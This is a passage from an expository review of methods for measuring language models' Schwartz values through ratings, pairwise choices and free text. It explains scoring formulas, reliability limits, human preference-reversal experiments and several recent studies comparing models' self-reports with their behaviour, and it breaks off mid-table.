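# Whether Language Models Have One Stable Set of Values Across Ratings, Choices and Generated Text, and How to Test It

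## How a language model's values are measured

To find out which values a language model favours, researchers have it rate statements, make it choose between options, or let it write freely and look for values in the text. Each method yields a value profile, a list of scores or ranks showing how much weight the model gives to each of several values. Researchers often merge the results into one profile per model.

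A model can favor different responses depending on how it is asked, so researchers need to check that results from different methods agree before merging them. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave a situation involving divorce to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). In one set of prompts, the model saw five possible responses one at a time and rated how similar each was to its own thoughts. It gave the highest rating, 4.50 out of 6, to a response about personal growth and building a support network. In another set, it saw the responses in pairs and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse. A different response won all eight of its comparisons, against each of the other four in both presentation orders, so position alone cannot explain the result. The last prompt offered no responses to choose from, and the model wrote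 about consulting an attorney, making a plan and regaining control.

STONIC, an August 2026 study, tested whether ratings, choices and free answers reflect one set of values by presenting 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in all three formats. Its models are open-weight and mostly have between 7 and 35 billion parameters, which makes them smaller than the frontier systems of late 2026.

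Rating, choice and free text are elicitation interfaces, the forms in which a researcher asks and a model answers. Value identity is the hypothesis that a single profile, particular to the model, underlies its answers in every interface, regardless of the tool used to measure the values in them. GLM-4.7-Flash's answers seem hard to reconcile with that hypothesis, and not only in the divorce case. Across all the situations, stimulation and benevolence rank highest in its rating profile, self-direction and benevolence in its choice profile, and security and achievement in its free-answer profile. The choice profile calls for some caution because the model gave a usable answer to only 53% of the choice prompts.

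### Schwartz's ten values

Those value names come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide what people do. He derives ten of them from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of social coordination and the survival of groups.

| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
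| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
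| Tradition | Respect for inherited custom and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, and one act can often serve both. Someone who follows tradition, for example, usually conforms as well. Values far apart on the circle conflict. Pursuing personal success tends to obstruct helping others, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The circular structure can also be used to predict how other variables correlate with values. Religiosity, for instance, usually has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism, and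 the correlation falls step by step from tradition to hedonism in both directions around the circle.

A language model has no bodily needs and no group that must survive, so the derivation does not apply to it. The ten values can still serve as common dimensions for describing models, and Chetvergov and colleagues use them to report results without claiming that the list is exhaustive.

Schwartz usually measures values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. As Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, each item describes a person, such as a woman to whom it is important to have a good time (hedonism) or never to annoy anyone (conformity). Respondents mark how much that person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so they can answer without a worked-out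 theory of their own values. The items name no particular setting because the theory treats values as goals that apply across settings.

Raw PVQ ratings mislead, because some respondents give high marks to everything. Suppose that one person rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. Their priorities are the same, yet the first person's rating for power equals the second person's rating for benevolence. The standard remedy is to subtract each respondent's own average. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbots' readings of their values, gives the formula for the 57-item version:

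centred score for a value = mean rating on that value's items − mean rating on all 57 items

Both people in the example now score +1, 0 and −1. Because that version has three items for each of the 19 narrower values, the centred scores must add up to zero, and one value can rise only if another falls. The scores show priorities but not overall enthusiasm, so a respondent who warmly endorses everything can end up with the same profile as one who barely endorses anything.

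### From prompt to profile

To measure values from ratings, a researcher shows the model an item, converts the phrase it chooses to a number, averages the numbers for each value and subtracts the overall mean. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 models in *Value Portrait*. They used 104 situations, including the divorce case, from real chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and an advice column. The model GPT-4o wrote five responses to each situation. They chose these items over the questionnaire's portraits partly because models have probably seen the portraits in training. To reduce the influence of wording, they gave each model every item in six prompts, which combined three phrasings with two orders of the answer options, and averaged the results.

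The value behind a paragraph of advice about a failing marriage is less obvious than the value behind a PVQ item, so someone has to decide which value each response stands for. Han and colleagues had an average of 46 participants rate how similar each response was to their own thoughts and then fill in the 21-item PVQ. A response counts as a benevolence item if its ratings have a correlation of at least .3 with participants' benevolence scores. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which covers 23 closed and 83 open-source models, instead derives Schwartz values from survey answers. Annotators marked each survey item as counting for or against one or more of the ten values, and a model's profile is the weighted sum of its answers.

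Choices need more work, since each answer only compares two options. The plainest summary is a win rate, the share of a value's comparisons that it won. Win rates depend on the opposition, though: a value that mostly met power will look stronger than one that mostly met benevolence. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving every value a single strength and letting the gap between two strengths fix the probability of a win:

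P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Software then searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose that a model picks security over achievement in 75% of their conflicts, and achievement over power in 75% of theirs. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the fitted strengths imply odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for security over power. If the model actually picks security over power half the time, no single scale fits its choices, and a table of fitted scores will hide the misfit unless the researcher checks for it. Elo scores, which come from chess, make the same assumption in other units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which puts 3 to 1 at about 191 points. Researchers usually update Elo scores one comparison at a time:

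new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current scores imply, and K sets the size of each update. Because the scores change after each comparison, the order of the comparisons can affect the final scores.

Free-text answers contain no ratings, so a person, a classifier or another language model has to score them. STONIC's main scorer uses two models. The first extracts the statements that express a value. The second, ValueLlama, judges which of the ten values each statement concerns and whether it supports or opposes them. The direction matters because a text can mention power in order to reject it. Each answer becomes ten signed numbers, and averaging these over situations gives the profile. Some scorers record only that a value is present, and different scorers can produce different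 profiles from the same text.

Chetvergov and colleagues also used a scorer to build their rating and choice profiles, by running it over the prewritten responses. If the model rated a response above the average for its situation, they added the response's ten numbers to the rating profile, weighted by how far the rating exceeded that average. For each choice, they added the winner's numbers minus the loser's to the choice profile, but only if the model picked the same response in both presentation orders. The label "stimulation and benevolence" for GLM-4.7-Flash's ratings therefore depends partly on the scorer. The rating and choice profiles also share the same scored responses, which the free-answer profile does not use. This could produce some extra agreement between ratings and choices.

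### Comparing two profiles

GLM-4.7-Flash's top value scores +.026 in its ratings and +.135 in its free answers. Nobody should conclude that it holds the second value five times as strongly, because the two procedures produce numbers on different scales. Researchers therefore compare the order of the values, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the values within each profile, take the difference d between a value's two ranks, and compute

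ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With ten values, swapping two neighbours barely matters (ρ = .99), but swapping the first and the last while leaving the other eight in place brings ρ down to .02. Ten is also a small number to correlate. About one pair in twenty of completely random orders lands beyond ±.65, so a respectable coefficient for a single model may be luck.

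A high coefficient may also reflect an order of values that most models share. Most of the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested put benevolence, security and self-direction near the top and power, achievement and tradition near the bottom. If nearly all models share that order, one model's ratings will correlate well with another model's choices. A high coefficient would then not establish value identity, which requires a profile specific to the model.

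Low coefficients are also ambiguous, because their interpretation depends on reliability, which is how closely a measurement agrees with itself when repeated. At temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word, repeating a prompt exactly will mostly return the same answer, so it provides little information. A useful repeat changes something that should not matter, such as the phrasing, the order of the options or the choice of items.

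The usual statistic for consistency among items is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when items for the same value go up and down together across respondents, and also when there are more items. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .64 for people on the 40-item PVQ. Han and colleagues report .76 (tradition) to .96 (power) for language models on their benchmark, Value Portrait. The number of items alone could account for this gap. The PVQ has about four items per value, and Value Portrait has 549 links between items and values, or about 55 per value. Four items with an alpha of .64 have an average correlation of about .31 with one another, and fifty items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .96.

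A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. It can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy. Han and colleagues have evidence that their items are valid for people, since the items track people's PVQ scores. Using the items on models requires a further assumption, that a response which picks out benevolent humans also picks out benevolent models. Merging ratings, choices and text takes convergent validity for granted, meaning that different methods meant to measure the same thing agree.

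Reliability limits how much convergence anyone can observe. Treat each measured score as a true score plus random error, with the errors in the two measurements unrelated. The error dilutes the correlation between the true scores, and the observed correlation becomes

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is a ceiling on the expected correlation. If ratings have a reliability of .90 and free-answer scores have a reliability of .40, the ceiling is the square root of .36, or .60. This is the correlation to expect even if both interfaces expressed exactly the same values. An observed correlation of .45 would then correspond to a true correlation of .75 (.45 divided by .60), so the agreement is stronger than it looks. The formula is exact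 for ordinary correlations but only a guide for rank correlations. It also fails when the two measurements share a source of error, such as a common scorer, because shared error can push the observed correlation above the ceiling.

The divorce case is not enough to estimate these reliabilities. GLM-4.7-Flash made the same choice when the options were reversed, but there is only one sample of its free answer, and the scorers that read it do not always agree. A second answer to a reworded prompt might have been closer to the ratings or further from them.

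## Rival accounts of what lies behind the answers

GLM-4.7-Flash's conflicting answers about the divorce have at least five possible explanations. The model may have a single value profile that every method measures with some error. It may have stable values that vary with the situation in a repeatable way. It may form a preference only when a task requires one, so that different tasks produce different preferences. Training may have given it a description of its own values that does not govern its other behaviour. Or it may have no preference among the responses, with the layout of the question determining its answers.

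The single-profile account is the value identity hypothesis with random error added. It holds only if every pair of interfaces agrees, apart from that error. As Chetvergov and colleagues point out, a model whose ratings predict its choices may still express a different profile in its free answers. If the account is right, disagreements should also shrink as a researcher averages over more questions, and they should not lean consistently in one direction. Experiments on people have produced disagreements that do lean in one direction.

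### A preference reversal in numbers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students choose between two bets and later put a price on each. One student faced this pair:

- Bet A: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 of losing 150
- Bet B: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and 1 in 36 of losing 100

On average the bets are worth almost the same. Bet A yields (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385 points, and Bet B yields (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36, or about 386.

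The student chose Bet B all three times. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of the interview that followed, his selling prices were 500, 650 and 550 points for Bet A and 400 every time for Bet B. Either method looks reliable on its own, but he preferred B when choosing and valued A more when pricing. The interviewer then showed him how this could make him lose points. If A is worth 550 to him, he should be willing to buy it for 550. Since he would rather play B, he should then swap A for B, and since B is worth 400 to him, he should sell it for 401. He would then hold neither bet, have lost 149 points, and could repeat the same trades. He saw the point, but he still said that he would be happier playing B, and he did not want to part with A for 399.

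Many others answered as he did. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs, and about an hour later they named selling prices for the bets. Of these students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

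Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. In their noise-only model, a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, which is the same in both tasks, and sometimes reports the wrong preference. Choices have one error rate and prices another. Whatever those two rates are, the model implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

where a is the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks, d the share that favour the long shot in both, b the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share that do the opposite. The observed shares were a = .085, b = .425, c = .031 and d = .459, which gives about .295. But p(1 − p) can never exceed .25, so random error alone cannot produce these answers.

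Indifference does not explain these contradictions either. Students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average rating was 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic favor the explanation that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little, so long shots get high prices. A choice has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two possible wins correlated .55 with how many people priced the long shot higher and −.03 with how many chose the safe bet. The difference between the two possible losses correlated .82 with choices and had no differential effect on prices. *Response-Induced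 Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, their replication in Las Vegas, found the same reversals among casino patrons.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, generalise the idea by proposing that the weight people give an attribute depends on how they respond. The most important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one until it is as good as the other. In the experiments reported in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, ratings fell between choices and matching. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that ratings and buying prices put gambles in different orders, but their data did not fit contingent weighting. They propose that the process of judgment changes with the method. If only the process changes, the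 same underlying evaluations could still produce both orders, so even a clear reversal does not show how stable those evaluations are.

A language model need not share these human habits, but the same kind of prediction can still apply. If the task constructs the preference, the disagreement between two interfaces should follow from features of the tasks, and most models should shift in the same direction. For example, a model might choose its most important value more often than its ratings would suggest.

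### If-then signatures

Personality psychologists have long known that people who are, say, more conscientious than others in one situation are often not so in the next. The usual remedy is to average over many situations. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k situations whose scores have a correlation of r with one another:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

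If behaviour in one situation correlates with behaviour in another at only r = .10, the average over 50 situations still has a reliability of .85. An average can therefore be reliable even when behaviour is barely consistent from one situation to the next, and this also applies to a model's average over thousands of prompts.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, object that averaging behavior across situations discards part of what is stable about a person. They argue that much of the variation follows if-then rules specific to the individual, who might do X if A happens but Y if B happens.

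Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers scored each child against the average for that situation, which removes any tendency shared by all the children, such as reacting badly to teasing. They then split the occasions into two sets and correlated each child's pattern of scores across the five situations in one set with that child's pattern in the other. If the remaining variation were noise, these correlations should average zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk.

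One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached. Another was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. The average correlations are modest, so a lot of noise remains, but an overall aggression score would not show these patterns.

A language model with an equivalent disposition would favour security over self-direction in medical questions and the opposite in career questions, and would repeat this pattern with new questions of both kinds. *GYROval* (2026) describes an analysis that could detect this. Trhlik and colleagues tested nine models in five deployment contexts and divided the variation in the results into parts due to the model, the context and the interaction of the two. If-then dispositions would show up in the interaction. Random error can also show up there, so an interaction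 counts as a disposition only if it reappears with new questions.

A model might respond to each interface as a different situation, so that it is always cautious when asked for advice and always enthusiastic when given a rating scale. Researchers have to compare models to distinguish this from a preference that the task constructs. A pattern found in only one model suggests a disposition of that model, while a shift in nearly all models suggests an effect of the task, although models with similar training could also share dispositions.

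### Self-descriptions and missing preferences

People's descriptions of themselves have some basis in what they do. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students and found that those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But the if-then patterns of these students, meaning how their behaviour varied with the situation, had an average stability near .5, compared with almost zero for students who considered themselves inconsistent.

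Training can teach a model what to write about its own character without changing how it advises a user or picks between two actions. Its self-reports would then agree with one another however the question was phrased, but they would predict little about its other behavior.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured a related gap. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. From each model's choices on 400 problems of each type, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave each attribute, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named matched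 the one that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. When the prediction is wrong, the attribute that contributed most to it supports the option the model rejected, so a model that gives a reason for its real choice will not match. But even if every match came from a correctly predicted choice, the match rate among those choices would be only .610 / .804, or 76%, so a real gap remains. Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the one that best explained the actual choice. Removing the better-explaining attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. Giving a reason for one choice is a smaller task than describing one's values, and none of the attributes was a Schwartz value. Still, these models' reports and behaviour differed even when the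 report immediately followed the choice.

A model may have no preference on many items. It still has to answer, and its answer may depend on which option comes first or which number it tends to pick on a six-point scale. GLM-4.7-Flash made the same choice in both presentation orders in the divorce case, so it seems to have had some preference there. It may have none on other items, and any of the other accounts could hold for the items where it has one.

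### Predictions

The accounts predict different results when a researcher changes one thing at a time. In the table, a model's "distinctive profile" is its profile minus the average profile of all tested models.

| Account | Question repeated in new words | Interface changes | Scorer changes | Neutral answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One profile plus noise | Small changes with no direction, which average out | Same distinctive profile, as far as reliability permits | Same order of values, apart from noise | Neutral where two values nearly tie; other choices unchanged |
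| If-then dispositions | Same profile within each kind of situation | Same pattern across situations, unless the interface acts as a situation | Pattern across situations survives | "Depends" on vague items, then a commitment once the prompt adds detail |
| Preferences constructed by the task | Stable answers within an interface | A shift that follows from the task, in the same direction for most models | Shift remains | Few neutral answers, though the extra option may change the task |
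| Trained self-description | Stable self-reports | Self-reports agree with one another but predict other behaviour poorly | Gap remains | Neutral where training favours neutrality, perhaps only in self-reports |
| No preference on many items | Answers flip with wording or option order | No agreement beyond shared habits of format | Scorers find different values in the same text | Many neutral answers |

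Changing the scorer doesn't change the model's text, so it tests only the measurement. If a disagreement between two interfaces disappears under another scorer, the model probably didn't cause it.

Neutral answers are easy to misread. A model may reply "depends" because it is indifferent, because its developers trained it to avoid taking sides, or because the question leaves out details that a sensible answer would need. When researchers supply those details, a model with if-then dispositions should give a definite answer, while an indifferent one should not.

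### When little is at stake

The same values can produce different answers when the stakes differ. Someone can rate honesty above kindness and still praise a friend's ugly scarf without being inconsistent, because the white lie is only a minor breach of honesty and the truth would hurt.

A single profile can accommodate the case if each option's support depends on both the values and the stakes:

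support for an option = sum over values of (weight of the value × how much the option serves it)

If honesty has a weight of 2 and kindness a weight of 1, the same weights can favor praising the scarf but telling the truth when the friend asks whether a lump looks serious enough for a doctor. If the truth about the scarf serves honesty by 1 and praise serves kindness by 3, praise scores higher, 3 to 2. If the truth about the lump serves honesty by 4 and false comfort serves kindness by 3, the truth scores higher, 8 to 3.

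This defence only works if weights fitted to one set of choices predict new ones. Researchers also have to score the stakes before seeing the choices, because they could otherwise explain any answer by picking a convenient stake afterwards. Freedman and Toni's experiment roughly met these conditions, since the levels of the attributes were visible. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate on new choices than the fitted weights. But they fitted separate weights for each theme, model and reasoning setting, so their result does not show that weights fitted to choices about drugs also predict choices about software, let alone ratings.

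The objection is strongest when general questionnaire ratings conflict with choices in specific dilemmas, because a questionnaire item has no particular stakes. It is much weaker for the divorce case, where GLM-4.7-Flash rated and later compared the same responses in the same situation. If a response's appeal is a weighted sum of the values it serves, the response with the highest sum should get the highest rating and win its comparisons. Instead, the top-rated response lost to another in both presentation orders.

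The rating and choice prompts contained slightly different questions. A defender of stable values could also argue that seeing two responses together reveals a drawback that is easy to miss when rating one alone. That may be true, but it would mean the format changed which considerations affected the model's answer, as the constructed-preference account holds. The free answer is harder to judge because a model that writes its own response can choose a course of action with different stakes.

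### The case for a stable core, and the case against

Some developers try to build a stable core into their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to be safe and beneficial "across all circumstances" (*Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). The document describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic also acknowledges there that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

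Anthropic's training of Claude towards a written character could produce that character in everything Claude does, or it could produce a fluent description of the character and a smaller change in the rest of Claude's behaviour. The training therefore makes both a single profile and a trained self-description more plausible, and we cannot tell which is correct from consistent self-reports.

The September 2026 paper *Do LLMs Have Values?* provides evidence for both sides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that models "swing" between answers on subjective tasks. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each question at temperature 0.2, which leaves little randomness. The models' answers were highly consistent on mathematics, but they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in the subjective task.

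That task was to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. Each tweet has a marked correct answer, and the task involves no conflict between values, so the result is weak evidence about values. The inconsistency may also be milder than the figure suggests. If one deviating run makes a question count as inconsistent, a model that gives its most common answer 87% of the time will be inconsistent on about half of all questions over five runs, since .87⁵ is about .50.

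Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable core of values. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios and treated its answers as points in the space of the ten Schwartz values. Each model's points clustered tightly, and the advanced models' clusters lay close together, at or beyond the edge of the human range. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers were less spread out than those of any national sample of people.

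The comparison with nations can make the models look more consistent than they are, though, because a country's spread comes from many different people, while a model's comes from one system answering repeatedly. One person who took the survey thousands of times would presumably also vary less than a country. The models' clouds of answers also lie close together, so they don't show that each model has its own profile. And because the answers are ratings on survey items, training a model to describe itself in a particular way could produce the same compact clouds.

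The models' profiles also changed systematically with context. When Zhang and colleagues added economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community or social hierarchy to the prompts, norms significantly affected eight of the ten values and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. This looks more like values that respond to the situation than like random error around a fixed point. To establish if-then dispositions, researchers would also have to show that each model has its own pattern of shifts.

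The spread of answers for the paper's two Claude models was .453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and .480 for Claude Opus 4.6, against .065 to .221 for the ten other models it lists as closed. If the spread is noise, it counts against the Claude models having a consistent character, which their developer has published as an aim. But a model that adapts to circumstances in a principled way will also give varied answers across 625 scenarios. Rewording the scenarios and running them again would help to separate the two explanations, because a disposition would produce a similar pattern of answers each time and noise would not.

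## Ratings: why questionnaire answers agree with each other and what they predict

Recent models mostly give similar ratings to questionnaire items about the same value. Earlier models often did so only with help from the prompt. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4-0314 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. With only the standard instructions, the models rated items for the same value inconsistently. Among 19 values, GPT-4-0314 ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th. In a sample of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, obeying rules came 16th and caring for people close to oneself came first.

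The ratings became coherent when Rozen and colleagues told each model to answer as a person with one value, such as protecting the natural environment. Over 300 runs per model, the average order of the values then correlated with the human order at .75 to .85. The values also formed much the same circle as they do in people.

Rozen and colleagues found out how this happens. A model that answered as someone devoted to one value gave that value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower scores and the values opposite it the lowest. In five of the six models, the scores followed a wave around the circle. If the wave were an exact cosine and the personas were spread evenly, the result across personas would be

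correlation between two values = cos(angle between them on the circle)

With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at .95 and opposites at close to −1. So a model can reproduce the human structure without having priorities of its own, if it has learned which values go together in people and applies this to whatever role the prompt describes.

### Questionnaires against the probability of a response

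Newer models are usually consistent without such a persona, but their ratings may not predict anything else. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two profiles for each of eight open-weight models. These were a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS), with 4 to 235 billion parameters.

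The first profile came from ratings on the 40-item and 21-item PVQ. The second used the 520 prewritten responses in Value Portrait, which Han and colleagues had linked to values through human ratings. This time the model neither rated the responses nor chose between them. Song and colleagues calculated how likely it was to write each one in reply to the user's query. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score for a value c is

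score(c) = (1 / |S_c|) × Σ over s in S_c of [ (1 / |R_c,s|) × Σ over r in R_c,s of log P(r | s) ]

where S_c is the set of situations with at least one response linked to the value, and R_c,s is the set of those responses in situation s. Suppose that two benevolence responses to one query have log-probabilities of −40 and −60, and that the only benevolence response to another query has −70. The averages for the two queries are −50 and −70, so benevolence scores −60. Averaging within each query first stops a query with several benevolence responses from counting more than the rest.

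The two PVQ versions had an average rank correlation of .74 with each other, but the probability profile had an average correlation of only .31 with the 40-item version and .28 with the 21-item version. These correlations varied a lot between models. With the 40-item version, the correlation was .72 for Qwen2.5-72B and −.08 for Qwen3-30B. The Big Five personality traits showed the same gap, with correlations of .77 between two questionnaires and .26 and .11 between questionnaires and probabilities. Only power and hedonism moved in a consistent direction from one profile to the other. Power ranked higher in the probability profile of all eight models than in their ratings, and hedonism ranked lower.

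Could noise explain the gap? If .74 is taken as the reliability of the questionnaire, the ceiling formula gives the reliability that the probability profile would need for a perfect true correlation to look like .31:

.31² / .74 = .13

That is very low, but the probability profiles may really be that unreliable. Song and colleagues measured eta-squared, the share of variation in item scores explained by which value an item belongs to. For ratings on the 40-item PVQ it averaged .526, compared with .231 expected if the items were grouped at random. For the probabilities it averaged .038, about the same as the .040 expected from random grouping. If responses for the same value are no more alike than responses picked at random, their averages give hardly any reliable information about how the values rank. The two models with the highest eta-squared, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, also had the highest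 agreement with the 40-item PVQ. An unreliable measure would produce this pattern, but eight models are too few to establish it.

The correlation of .31 is weak evidence that a model has one stable profile in its ratings and a different stable one in its writing. The model may have no general order of values when it writes, or log-probabilities may be too crude to detect one. Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, and the formula does not compare a response with the other four responses to the same query, so long responses and unusual topics can lower the scores of the values linked to them. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with the average log-probability per token, which removes the effect of length but not of topic, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained significant.

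Song and colleagues also checked whether Value Portrait and the questionnaires measure related things, and in people they do. Participants gave higher similarity ratings to responses that matched their own questionnaire profiles, even when the links between responses and values had been estimated from other participants. When Song and colleagues scored the responses by people's average ratings instead of model probabilities, eta-squared was .084, against .023 for random grouping. The responses therefore carry information about values, but the check doesn't show that log-probabilities can extract it, because people rated the responses rather than writing them. Han and colleagues found high alphas when models rated these responses, which also suggests that the items alone are not the problem, although alpha compares models while eta-squared compares items within one model.

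### Disguised items and assumed identities

Questionnaire items usually make their subject obvious. Song and colleagues showed seven of the models each item with definitions of values or traits and asked whether the item measured them. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the true matches and adds few false ones. The average F1 was .69 to .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for Value Portrait. A model that recognises three items as being about benevolence can rate all three alike without any disposition to be benevolent.

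To test this, they rewrote the items of the 40-item PVQ and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to make their subject less obvious. For example, "talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, eta-squared fell from .492 to .241, with a drop in all eight models. Random grouping would give .093, so the rewriting removed about 63% of the consistency above chance. On the PVQ, eta-squared fell from .526 to .432, which is about 32% of the consistency above chance. This drop appeared in only five of the eight models and was not statistically significant (p = .078).

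The result may be weaker for values because the rewritten PVQ items did not hide the values well. The models' F1 fell only from .70 to .63 on these items, so they still recognised most of the values. The experiment is good evidence that recognition makes personality ratings more consistent, but it does not show how much of the consistency in value ratings would remain if models could not identify the value.

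Song and colleagues also told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or an older adult, someone on the political left or right, or someone with or without a university education. They compared the changes in each value profile with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The similarity averaged .60 for the 40-item PVQ, .47 for the 21-item PVQ and −.03 for the probabilities. The questionnaire answers reproduced the direction of many group differences, but the shifts were 3 to 3.5 times as large as the differences between real groups, relative to the spread of each profile.

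The −.03 averages large positive and negative figures. For the probabilities, similarity was −.59 for men and .62 for women, and −.69 for the right and .65 for the left. Real groups in such a pair differ from the population average in roughly opposite directions. If both personas shifted the model's probabilities in the same way, one would seem to match its group and the other to contradict it, as happened here. Adding a persona may therefore change the style of a model's likely responses, whichever group the prompt names.

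These probabilities are still an imperfect measure of free behaviour, because the five responses to a query are fixed and the model might write something quite different from all of them. Song and colleagues sampled ten responses per situation from each model and ranked them together with the five prewritten ones by log-probability. The highest-ranked prewritten response had a median rank of 4 and a mean rank of 5.7 out of 15. If the prewritten responses were as probable as the model's own, the best of the five would have a mean rank of about 2.7. At least one prewritten response was usually plausible, but the models tended to give higher probabilities to their own text. Scoring what models write avoids this problem, and in STONIC the correlation between questionnaire and text profiles was close to zero.

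### A questionnaire written for language models

Psychologists wrote the PVQ and the Big Five questionnaires for people, so poor predictions might only mean that human categories fit models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users.

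Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together across models, and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The final version has 100 items. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every trait, and the first and second halves of the runs produced nearly the same five groups of items. So the models differ in how they describe themselves, and these differences are stable.

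To measure behaviour, the study had each of the 25 models reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, giving 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits. Three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
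|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

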